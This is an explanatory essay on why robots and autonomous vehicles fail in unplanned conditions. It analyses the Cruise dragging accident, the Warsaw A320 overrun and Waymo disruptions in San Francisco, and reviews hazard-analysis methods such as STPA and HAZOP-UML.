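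The same experiment suggests that robots often fail at a task without any fault. After training, they failed between 0.8% and 6.7% of test attempts, depending on the task. The fleet made 9,834 attempts during the day, so even the lowest of these rates would mean about 80 failed attempts, compared with 30 faults.

Hardware still matters. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) attributes 11 of a game-playing robot's failures to hardware and 9 to perception or reasoning. The robot's hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about five and a half hours of continuous play.

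How much human help a robot needs is another measure of reliability. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), walking robots navigated on their own for more than 80% of the distance and 90% of the time. A safety operator stepped in often but briefly, and only in some parts of each mission.

None of these figures measures how often robots hurt people, because a dropped phone and a crushed foot could each count as one failure. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes the shortage of data from service robots in real use as a major obstacle to studying the consequences of their failures.

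### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was in the next lane. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi.

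Cruise (2024) later sent a California regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The taxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
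| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel rotation and orders a stop |
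| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by starting to brake as soon as she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman emphasises the taxi's behaviour before she landed there. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could cross, but it checked only for collisions with the taxi itself. The taxi had also sped up by 8 mph while she was walking across its lane, although California's traffic code requires drivers to take care and slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

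Exponent's comparison with a human driver does not fully address Koopman's argument, because a cautious driver might already have been going more slowly. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned them.

Nobody disputes that the taxi should have stayed where it was after hitting her. It moved for the following reasons:

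1. The software had to work out which side of the taxi had been hit, and it relied on the position of the object it had been tracking just before the impact.
2. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors could see only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that the collision was on the taxi's side.
3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software followed a milder rule, which was to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there.
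4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.

The taxi eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement and one wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a sign of reduced driving ability. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

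### Which part failed

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The taxi had signaled that morning that one camera needed recalibration, but technicians had cleaned the sensors and confirmed that the problem was gone. A random hardware fault therefore seems unlikely.

The map was wrong, which is a configuration problem. Exponent lists the error as a contributing factor, so its finding of no software fault evidently does not cover the data the software used.

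The mistaken detection of a side collision looks like a functional insufficiency. The lidar worked, but it could not pick up most of a person lying against the car, and the software had no reliable way to make up for this. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

The pull-over rule did what its designers wanted, which was to move a taxi out of traffic after an incident. The taxi was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. Koopman notes that, despite the name, such a stop does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, so Cruise's remote staff had no chance to intervene. When they connected, within five seconds of the impact, the taxi was already pulling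 over. Koopman suggests the design may have been a response to public criticism of Cruise taxis for stopping and blocking traffic.

By the narrow definition of failure, perhaps only the map failed. The Counterfactual Test points to more causes, because the taxi would probably not have dragged her if the software had recognised a frontal collision, if the map had been right, or if the rule had required the taxi to wait for a person. The test does not support Exponent's ranking of the software's misreading of the collision as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor.

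The dragging is a better example of causes that combine than the crash in Tempe, because either of the taxi's two errors would have been fairly harmless in this situation without the other. The taxi misread a frontal collision, but with a correct map it would presumably have stayed in the outermost lane, where it already was. If it had read the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop even with the wrong map.

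It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen the combination. Cruise's staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the taxi should have tracked a pedestrian thrown from another car. But engineers could have foreseen that someone might be under a car after a collision without imagining the Nissan's role. Koopman advises establishing where every vulnerable person is, including under the vehicle, before it moves at all.

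### Learned components and updates

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often find the line of code that departs from the specification. A learned component gets its behaviour from training data, so there may be no such line, and its specification may be little more than a success rate. If a detector is required to recognise 99.9% of pedestrians and does so, it meets its specification even when it misses someone, although it has failed to do its job in that case.

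The Cruise taxi used a learned model to predict how people and vehicles would move. The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the taxi's lane in time, so the taxi kept accelerating towards her. But relying on this prediction left less time to react when something unexpected happened.

Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, argued that autonomous systems have new kinds of faults because their algorithms must work with limited time and information. For example, a system near the limits of its competence may assign such high confidence to a wrong conclusion that it discards the data that would correct it. Atkinson offered this partly as conjecture, but it describes a danger that inspecting the parts would not reveal.

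Updates make it even harder to tell whether a robot is intact. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots' shared software kept changing as they worked, and different robots could be running different versions. Training with 96 robots raised the success rate for packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%, but training with only eight made the robots worse at both that task and assembling stools. The update process had apparently worked as intended in both cases. Safety evidence for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Harper notes that even a mathematical proof about a program covers only the version it was proved for.

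British regulators have similar concerns. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies. These bodies raised difficulties such as new or changed functions, off-the-shelf parts, and robots that owners use beyond their original safety limits.

Software that was considered intact can later be judged defective without having changed. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct how they responded to collisions, but Exponent's analysis, dated the following month, found no software fault. Both judgements can be right, because the recall was based on what safety required, while Exponent was looking for malfunctions.

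### Insufficiency or design fault?

One could object that a functional insufficiency is just a design fault, since people chose the taxi's sensors, wrote its rules and decided which collisions to test. Carlson's older classification of robot failures supports this objection. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises it as a division between physical failures, which come from hardware or software faults, and human failures, which include design flaws. A robot getting lost in the snow would presumably count as a human failure.

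Much of the Cruise accident can fairly be blamed on design error. The software treated any object the taxi hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible person. It still let the taxi drive on seconds after such a collision without anyone checking, which most people would consider a design error. Companies also have an obvious reason to prefer a milder term.

The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different kinds of search. Engineers can find a coding mistake by comparing the program with its specification. But if the specification doesn't cover people under the car, that comparison won't reveal the omission. Harper makes the same point about formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification but not that the specified behaviour is right. Engineers have to look for the omission by studying the world in which the robot operates, even if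 they call both problems design faults.

Some insufficiencies remain even in the best available design. If Harper is right about Warsaw, earlier braking would have replaced one danger with another. Anyone who calls this a design fault would have to show that a better design existed.

A specification can reasonably be faulted if its designers, with the knowledge they had, could have written a safer one with acceptable trade-offs. Cruise's pull-over rule was faulty in this sense, because the company could have made its taxis wait for a remote operator after hitting what might be a person. If no safer specification was available, the remaining option is to restrict where and when the robot works. For example, the owner of a camera-guided forest robot could keep it indoors after the first heavy snowfall until someone records a new map.

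## Environments that no one fully specified

An owner who keeps a camera-guided robot out of the snow is narrowing its *operational design domain*, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and use for which its designers built it. A delivery robot's domain might cover daylight, light rain, temperatures above freezing and pavements at least 1.5 metres wide. A snowstorm at midnight is outside that domain, so the robot has to detect the change and stop, or a person has to notice and stop it.

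### Why a list of conditions is not enough

The simplest way to specify a domain is to list its conditions and set a limit for each. Suppose the list has ten conditions, such as rain, light and crowding, and permits three levels of each. That makes 30 entries, which a small team could test in a week. But the conditions can combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. At one hour per test, a single robot would need almost seven years to try them all.

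Some of those combinations will be worse than any single entry on the list. A robot's camera may cope with a wet pavement or a low sun alone, but together they produce glare that hides a kerb. Both conditions are within the domain, so nothing on the list would stop the robot from operating.

Designers can set limits on combinations of conditions, such as no driving on wet pavements within an hour of sunset, but this only helps with combinations that somebody thinks of. They can also test every pair of conditions, since ten conditions with three levels each have only 405 pairs of levels. Pairwise testing can still miss accidents that need three conditions, as the warehouse accident described earlier did.

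### Encounters that have nothing to do with the task

Other dangers are missing from the list because they are not part of the robot's job. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) call encounters with these dangers *non-mission interactions* in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*. They came up with the idea while looking for hazards in the design of a robot waiter at Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

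The robot was to wait until a customer called it, take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and deliver it. In six sessions between April and June 2011, the team went through these tasks with a standard set of guide words. For "omission", for example, they asked what would happen if the arm failed to move. This worked well for faults inside the robot. A weak grip would let a cup slip and spill the drink, so the team considered adding a separate pressure sensor.

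But the team kept drifting from the guide words to discussing the room. If the robot crosses the floor too fast, it could knock over a chair or, far worse, hit a child. None of the guide words led the team to consider a child, because delivering a drink does not involve one.

The team's written assumptions had a similar gap. They assumed that the floor would be flat, without stairs, and that any spill at the bar would drain away or bar staff would promptly clean it up. But they also imagined the robot working in a home, which may well have stairs and would rarely have bar staff to clean up spills.

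Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore distinguish the tasks that make up a robot's mission from those it needs to exist in a place without causing harm. They suspect that most tasks are of the second kind, and they use these non-mission tasks as a rough measure of autonomy. A driverless railway is automatic because its builders keep almost everything except trains off the track, or leave the exceptions to a supervisor, whereas a rover on another planet is autonomous because it has to deal with whatever it meets. Taking down the fence around a factory robot gives its designers many new non-mission tasks to plan for, even if its job stays the same.

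The evidence for "the great majority" is weak. The researchers analysed their own design, covered only part of it and did not count the tasks of each kind. Whether a task counts as part of the mission also depends on how the mission is worded. If the mission is to deliver drinks in a crowded café, avoiding children is arguably part of it.

Wherever the boundary is drawn, analysts who start from a description of the task will tend to miss whatever the description omits, and a manufacturer with a tidy set of guide words can come to believe that the analysis is complete. Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same omission in a published analysis of a robotic walking aid. The aid could cross a room on its own to reach its user, but the analysis listed no hazards from anything else that might be in the room. The researchers recommend surveying the surroundings before analysing the robot's own faults.

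### The Warsaw landing, second by second

The Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 met wind, rain and a wet runway. Pilots and designers know about these ordinary conditions, and the manuals had limits for several of them. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives enough detail to follow how they combined.

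The control tower twice told the crew that the wind was blowing from 160 degrees at 25 km/h, which would have meant a headwind of about 9 knots on that runway and some crosswind from the right. But a cold front was crossing the airport, and the weather service's data were reaching the tower late. The aircraft touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

The reference approach speed for the aircraft's weight was 130 knots. Two earlier crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots in wind shear if the runway was long enough, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. The crew aimed for 150 knots, but at 50 feet they were flying at about 159. With the tailwind, their ground speed was 172 knots.

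The pilot lowered the right wing to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The recorders registered the left wheels touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

Each main landing gear leg has a shock-absorbing strut that compresses only under a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. That was too little to compress both struts even with the wings level. He estimated that braking would still have been delayed by about four seconds in a level landing.

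**Braking logic.** The aircraft had three ways to slow down, and each had its own condition.

| Device | Condition for working |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift | Both main struts compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | The wheels on both main legs turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed |

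The pilot tried the brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down. They did not work, and he asked his colleague to help. Four seconds after touchdown, the crew set the reversers to full, which also had no effect. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

When the left strut finally compressed, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers opened fully within two seconds, and the wheel brakes began to work about two seconds later. But three of the four main tyres were badly worn, and the aircraft was aquaplaning, or sliding on a layer of water. It left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on. Slowing at its average rate, it would have stopped about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway.

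### Which conditions mattered

Leyman built a model of the landing to find out what would have happened if one condition had been different. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic figures, but the model matched the aircraft's progress along the runway to within a few metres.

| Single change | Distance from the start of the runway to a full stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |
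| Normal grip for a wet runway | 2,910 m |
| Spoilers and reversers released by one main leg and the nose wheel | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed at 50 feet only 20 knots above the reference | 2,700 m |

Either changing the braking logic or reducing the airspeed would have kept the aircraft on the runway, so both pass the Counterfactual Test. But the margins, 55 and 100 metres, are small for a model that relies on estimates.

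The effect of the water is harder to judge. Leyman argues that without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up and released the spoilers early, and the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,350 metres. He assumes that fast-turning wheels on one side were enough to release the spoilers. According to the Warsaw commission, the wheels on both sides had to be turning, and the left ones were barely on the ground, if at all.

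Leyman considered seven changes to the conditions of the landing. The distances saved by making each change alone add up to 1,575 metres, while making all seven together saves 1,500, so the conditions hardly interact in their effect on distance. But an overrun depends on whether the total distance exceeds the length of the runway. Several conditions that each make a landing a little longer can therefore combine to cause an overrun, even if none of them would do so alone.

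The pilots could in principle have foreseen the overrun by adding up the distances, but they lacked one of the numbers. Their manual explained how to correct the landing distance for icing or air pressure, but not for the extra speed it allowed in wind shear.

### Harper's and Ladkin's readings

Harper, who defends the delay in braking, acknowledges that he based his account partly on his memory of press reports. The official findings contradict his account in two places.

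The risk of veering off the side of the runway is a reason to hold back the wheel brakes, but the load condition applied to the spoilers and reversers instead. Opening the spoilers would have pushed the aircraft down onto its wheels, as it needed. The lock was presumably there to stop these devices from operating in flight, which justifies some condition but not necessarily this one. According to Leyman, Airbus's larger A330 and A340 required only one main leg and the nose wheel to be on the ground. He also understood that Airbus later changed the A320 so that it lost some lift immediately on touchdown. A better design was therefore probably available, and Warsaw is a weaker example of an unavoidable limit than Harper suggests.

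Harper also calls the controllers' mistake about the wind the principal cause. The tower's information was wrong, but the pilots had a display of the actual wind, their ground speed was about 20 knots higher than their airspeed, and they had talked about the wind changing. The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. It listed the braking design and the gap in the manual as factors that affected those decisions.

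The official findings support Ladkin's suggestion that the crew could have taken off again if they had known there was too little weight on the wheels. The bounce of the right wheels misled the crew into thinking that both main landing gear legs had touched down, and the commission criticised them for only trying to brake when they could have gone around.

Ladkin's reading explains the nine seconds on the runway better than it explains the approach. The crew already had information showing that the tailwind was too strong, and they continued anyway. Another indicator might not have helped two pilots who were struggling with brakes that weren't working. The pilots of Flight 447 also had more information than they could use.

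Warsaw does not quite fit the thesis that conditions acceptable on their own become dangerous together, because the tailwind was almost twice the limit and the airspeed was about 9 knots above even Lufthansa's allowance. Leyman calculates that an aircraft at exactly the permitted limits for both, landing with its wings level, would have stopped after 2,225 metres. The actual aircraft was outside its operating domain, and nobody on board acted on the signs. But Leyman also calculates that the braking logic worked only up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, just 3 knots more than Lufthansa allowed. Gusts in that weather could easily use up that margin.

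### One city, many robots

The weather front at Warsaw affected one aircraft as it landed, but a power cut or a flood can affect hundreds of robots running similar software in the same hour. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the clearest example because of its size. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

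On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait for an answer. Waymo suspended the service and acknowledged that the waiting cars had added to the congestion.

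Remote help can fail suddenly when many cars need it at once. Suppose that 500 cars each need help once every ten hours, and that each request takes a worker two minutes. Four workers can answer 120 requests an hour, which is more than twice the usual 50 and ample as long as the cars get into difficulty independently. But if a power cut makes all 500 cars request help within a few minutes, the last one waits about four hours.

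Waymo's cars also added to gridlock on 4 July 2026. In *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, Barmann (2026) mentions that day and the December blackout as earlier "traffic disasters" that the cars made worse. He does not say how many cars were involved on the Fourth or report any injuries, so his article shows only that the December problem was not a one-off.

The floods of 18 November 2026 are better documented. Heavy rain sent water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and flooded two lanes. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. A city supervisor's comments suggested that several Waymos had stalled on the street. Across the city, a passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over about ten times. He could no longer reach Waymo's passenger support line and guessed that too many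 people were calling. His experience does not establish that the staff who assist the cars were also overloaded.

Waymo had expected the storm. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. The service was still paused at 3 p.m. A second Waymo was disabled at another junction. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, likewise reports that several stranded cars caused traffic jams.

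Monthly averages can hide days like these. If every Waymo ride in California failed on one day in September and none failed on the other 29, the company could still report that about 97% of its rides succeeded that month.

### When a blocked street becomes dangerous

Most of the harm in these incidents was lost time for passengers and for other drivers stuck in traffic. Counting such events as accidents would exaggerate the danger, since Barmann reports no injuries from the Oak Street jam.

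A stopped car can still endanger people outside it. The woman who filmed the Waymo on Oak Street complained that it was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. If she was right, drivers had to go through deeper water to get past. About 15 minutes later, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater in another part of the city. Barmann does not connect the rescue with Waymo, but the rescue shows how dangerous the water was, and a traffic jam on the wrong street could have delayed the fire engine. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

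Stopping is usually safest for the passengers, and when one car stops on a quiet road it may be safest for everyone, but it is less safe when twenty cars stop on routes that ambulances need. Engineers who test one car at a time could easily miss this, because each car may pass.

Driving into the wrong place is a more direct danger. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that in May a Waymo carried a couple onto a highway and sped through a construction zone while police chased it. In the autumn, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed to traffic. Wilkins mentions no injuries, but any road workers in those lanes would have been at risk.

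### Is each surprise fixed once it has been seen?

Waymo's supporters can reply that robots learn from such events better than people do, because a company can correct every car at once, while a driver who gets stuck in a flood teaches nobody else. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recalls that covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Waymo calls such recalls standard steps in refining its technology and says that its cars make roads safer. The cars could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still keep failing in unexpected ways.

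The closed lanes are a good test of the reply because Waymo had seen the problem and tried to fix it. At least eight of its cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, when the company updated its software to make this less likely. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Wilkins adds that California has since barred Waymo from its freeways. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, also notes that software fixes have not always solved the company's problems.

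A correction can also replace one problem with another. According to Wilkins, Waymo's cars had previously driven into floodwater. On Oak Street, the car stopped in front of the water, which was much better for the passengers but blocked the lane. Whether or not Waymo had changed the software because of the earlier incidents, a car that avoids floodwater also needs a rule for where to wait.

Autonomous robots also meet unexpected situations when they move into new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that drives more will have more incidents even if each mile is getting safer.

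Both sides could be right. Suppose every city has 100 rare situations that confuse the cars, and 80 of them are the same everywhere. The company learns about 100 situations in the first city, but only 20 new ones in each later city. Expansion gets easier, as the company would expect, yet by the fifteenth city it has met 380 of these situations, 280 of them after the first city. To measure how fast the cars are improving, regulators would need to count new kinds of incident per million miles in each city, separately from old kinds that have come back.

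That count would still leave out the combinations that can arise in a familiar city. The power cut, the holiday gridlock and the flood all happened in San Francisco within a year. Their triggers had little in common, but the cars made traffic worse each time. A company that fixes only these triggers may not discover the next one until it happens. Cars that could reliably get out of other people's way would cause less trouble in all three situations.

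ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo and the city's mayor announced a pause in service from 23 November, before the next storm arrived. The pause narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not make them any better at handling floods. It is a sensible precaution against storms, which can usually be forecast, but it would not have helped in December 2025, when the power went out without warning.

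## Finding and containing dangerous combinations before an accident

A company can pause its cars before a storm because it already knows they handle floods badly. Accidents that people call "unpredicted" are harder to prepare for, and the word covers three different situations.

Sometimes a danger goes unnoticed because nobody looked for it. Dogramadzi and colleagues began designing their robot waiter by assuming that it could handle hot and cold drinks in the same way. The assumption was not careless, since they had cups with lids in mind, but it meant that anyone was unlikely to ask about scalds. A more systematic search can find dangers like this.

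Sometimes people consider a combination of conditions but judge it too rare to matter, as Cruise's staff seem to have done with the case of another car throwing a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The remedy is a better estimate of how often the conditions occur together, one that accounts for any cause they share.

Sometimes nobody could have known about the danger in advance. Engineers had apparently never seen the kind of icing that probably reduced the thrust of the Boeing 777 at Heathrow in 2008. More analysis would not have revealed it, so the only protection is a design that limits the harm whatever the cause.

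The distinction also matters legally. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, British practice requires a manufacturer whose robot hurts someone to show objectively that the harm was not foreseeable, that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm was outside its responsibility. The best evidence of which applied is a written list of the hazards the manufacturer considered, with reasons for dismissing any of them.

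### The size of the search

Suppose engineers list 20 conditions that might affect a home robot, such as the light, the floor surface and the battery charge, and give each condition three values. The conditions can combine in 3²⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion. At one combination per second, a computer would need about 110 years to simulate them all.

There are far fewer combinations of two or three values. The 20 conditions form 190 pairs with nine settings each, which gives 1,710 pairs of values. They form 1,140 groups of three with 27 settings each, which gives 30,780 triples of values. Every test sets all 20 conditions at once, so it covers 190 pairs of values and 1,140 triples. Covering all the pairs takes at least nine tests, and covering all the triples takes at least 27. The actual numbers needed for 20 conditions are higher, but still tiny compared with 3.5 billion.

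Whether this is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause an accident. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions behind reported software failures. In medical devices, 97% of failures required no more than two conditions, compared with 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. No failure in any of the programs required more than six.

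If robots behaved like these programs, a few thousand well-chosen simulations could cover nearly everything. There are several reasons to doubt this for robots in open settings:

- The programmers of a web server can list its inputs. In a home, the condition that matters may not be among the 20 on the list.
- Kuhn and colleagues counted what it took to make software fail. An injury also requires somebody to be in the way, and it may not require a failure at all.
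- Three values per condition leave out timing. A child who walks in half a second after the robot has checked the doorway is neither "present" nor "absent".
- Failures that need seven conditions are presumably very rare, so they may not have happened yet when the researchers collected their reports.

The finding is still a good reason to test combinations of three factors as well as pairs, since this takes little compute in simulation and would have caught many of the failures that testing pairs missed.

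### Estimating what remains unseen

Engineers cannot list the combinations they have missed, but they can estimate how much danger is left.

Suppose a fleet has run for n hours without an accident. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is ln 20, or about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the fleet would have had at least a 95% chance of an accident by now, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate.

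If a fleet runs for 300,000 hours without an accident, its operator can thus claim a rate below one per 100,000 hours. Claiming a rate below one per million hours would require 3 million hours without an accident, which would take 100 robots, each working eight hours a day, more than ten years.

The estimate assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. If it rained heavily in only 1% of the 300,000 hours, the fleet has just 3,000 hours of experience in heavy rain. The upper limit on its accident rate in those conditions is then one per 1,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit for all hours. A major software update also weakens the estimate, because the robots ran different software during the earlier hours.

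The other estimate uses past incidents, including near misses. Suppose a company has sorted 200 incidents into kinds, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind. About 30/200, or 15%, of future incidents should then be of new kinds. This works because an incident picked at random from the file can be treated as the latest to arrive. It would be new to the company if the file contained no other incident of its kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. Alan Turing devised this method during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

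This estimate assumes that incidents are independent and come from an unchanging mix, and that staff report every kind equally reliably. The 15% applies only to the next incident, and the share should fall as the company sees more kinds. A common cause can also distort the estimate. If one flood added 50 incidents of the same kind to the file, the estimate would drop to 30/250, or 12%, although the company had learned about only one flood.

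The result also depends on how finely staff sort the incidents. If they count a blocked ramp in rain and a blocked ramp in fog as different kinds, more incidents will be unique and the estimate will rise. The estimate doesn't measure severity either, since a new kind of incident could be anything from a scratched door to a death.

### STPA for a robot with a hot drink

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), one of the best-known methods for finding dangerous combinations, grew out of Leveson's theory of accidents as a problem of control. For example, engineers could use it to analyze a robot that brings hot tea to an elderly man in an armchair while his toddler granddaughter is visiting.

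The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. Here, someone could get hurt, the robot could damage the home, or the man could go without his tea.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) repeats the STPA handbook's three criteria for a hazard. A hazard must be a state of the system, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be a state that the system never needs to be in. "A toddler is in the room" is not a hazard because it describes the environment. "The robot is carrying hot tea" is not a hazard because the robot must carry hot tea to do its job. Two states that do qualify are "an uncovered hot drink is within reach of someone who did not ask for it" and "the robot has let go of a cup that nothing else supports".

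Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The man controls the robot by speaking to it or pressing a stop button. The robot's software controls its arm and wheels and receives information from cameras and a force sensor in the gripper. The man's daughter, who set up the map, and the manufacturer, which sends updates, are also controllers. The drawing can already reveal a gap. In this home, nobody can tell the software that a toddler is visiting.

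The analysts then look for unsafe control actions by asking, for each command, when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, mistime it or hold it for the wrong duration.

| | "Let go of the cup" | "Stop moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The man is touching the cup but not holding it | The robot is moving fast with a full cup, and the tea slops out |
| Omitted | The man has a firm hold and is pulling the cup towards him | The toddler runs in front of the robot |
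| Too early or too late | The gripper opens before the cup reaches the table | The robot stops only after bumping into the toddler |
| Wrong duration | The gripper opens partway and closes again, tipping the cup | The robot starts again when the toddler leaves the camera's view, although she is now holding on to its base |

The last entry resembles the accident at the bottling plant, where a forklift restarted as soon as its sensor no longer detected an obstacle.

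For each unsafe action, the analysts look for scenarios that might cause it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI systems in general. It looks for causes in the controller's decision rules, its picture of the process, the process itself, the actuators, the sensors and any delays.

Suppose the toddler starts climbing onto the man's lap, and he pushes the cup away to protect her. The force sensor measures the push correctly, but the software treats any firm force from a hand as a sign that the person has taken the cup, so the gripper opens. The man's intention, the software's rule and the toddler's presence together cause a scald, even though every part of the robot has worked as specified.

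**Constraints.** Finally, the analysts write rules that would block the scenarios. For example, the robot must not let go of the cup until a hand or table has held its full weight for one second. It must also keep a lid on hot drinks while moving, and after stopping for a person it must check all around its base before moving again. Engineers can test each rule. They should also check the new rules against the analysis table, because a gripper that waits for a second may frustrate a man who is pulling at the cup.

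In a table like this, ten commands give 40 cells, and a supervisor can easily check that none is blank. But there is no similar way to check that the analysts have thought of every circumstance in which a command could be dangerous. They could fill in every cell without considering, for example, that a toddler might visit.

### HAZOP-UML

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as temperature and flow. For example, the team combines "reverse" with "flow" to ask what would happen if a liquid ran backwards through a pipe.

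Guiochet adapted the method to robots that work with people. The analyst applies the guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design, instead of to physical quantities. The diagrams show the conditions that must hold for each task and the messages and physical contact between the person and the robot.

One of the robots was a motorised walking aid that helps patients stand up. Standing up had nine conditions, including that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying six guide words to each condition gave 54 possible deviations. Applying the guide word "no" to the robot's position led the analyst to consider a patient who tries to stand up while the robot is in the wrong place, and falls.

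Guiochet reports results for three robots. These figures cover the task conditions and the messages:

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking aid | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Mobile factory robot with an arm | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Later factory robot that carries parts | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. For the walking aid, the method found every hazard that a workshop of experts had found, as well as some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

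This shows that the method was more thorough than the workshop, but nobody had an independent list of all the hazards to check whether it was complete. The table also suggests that a lot depends on the analyst. A different person studied each robot, and the share of deviations they could interpret ranged from 6% to 45%, although the robot with the lowest share had the most hazards.

Guiochet acknowledges that the method's diagrams and tables do not mention environmental conditions, although the same task may go differently in good and bad light. This gap matters a great deal for finding dangerous combinations. The method also leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electric shock, which existing standards cover.

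### Surveying the environment

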